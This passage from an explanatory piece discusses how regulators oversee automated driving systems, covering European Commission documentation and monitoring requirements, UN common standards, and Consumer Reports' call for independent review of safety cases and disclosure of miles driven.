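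Regulators also have a reasonable case, because fixed tests alone would leave the same uncertainty and give nobody a duty to look for what the tests missed. The European Commission says it requires documentation and monitoring in addition to tests because these systems are complex. Before approval, the manufacturer must also show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving. According to UN News, the global rules aim to strengthen trust by holding all manufacturers to common standards. Human drivers also gain most of their experience after passing a test, although an automated system's mistake, unlike a human driver's, can be repeated across thousands of cars.

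The disagreement is partly about consent, which better statistics can't settle. But the regulators' defence also depends on whether outsiders can check the manufacturer's claims and the results on the road. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supported much of the draft global regulation but warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. It also asked for reports to include the miles driven with the ADS engaged. Outsiders need that figure to work out a crash rate, since ten crashes could mean that a fleet is dangerous or just that it drives a lot of miles.
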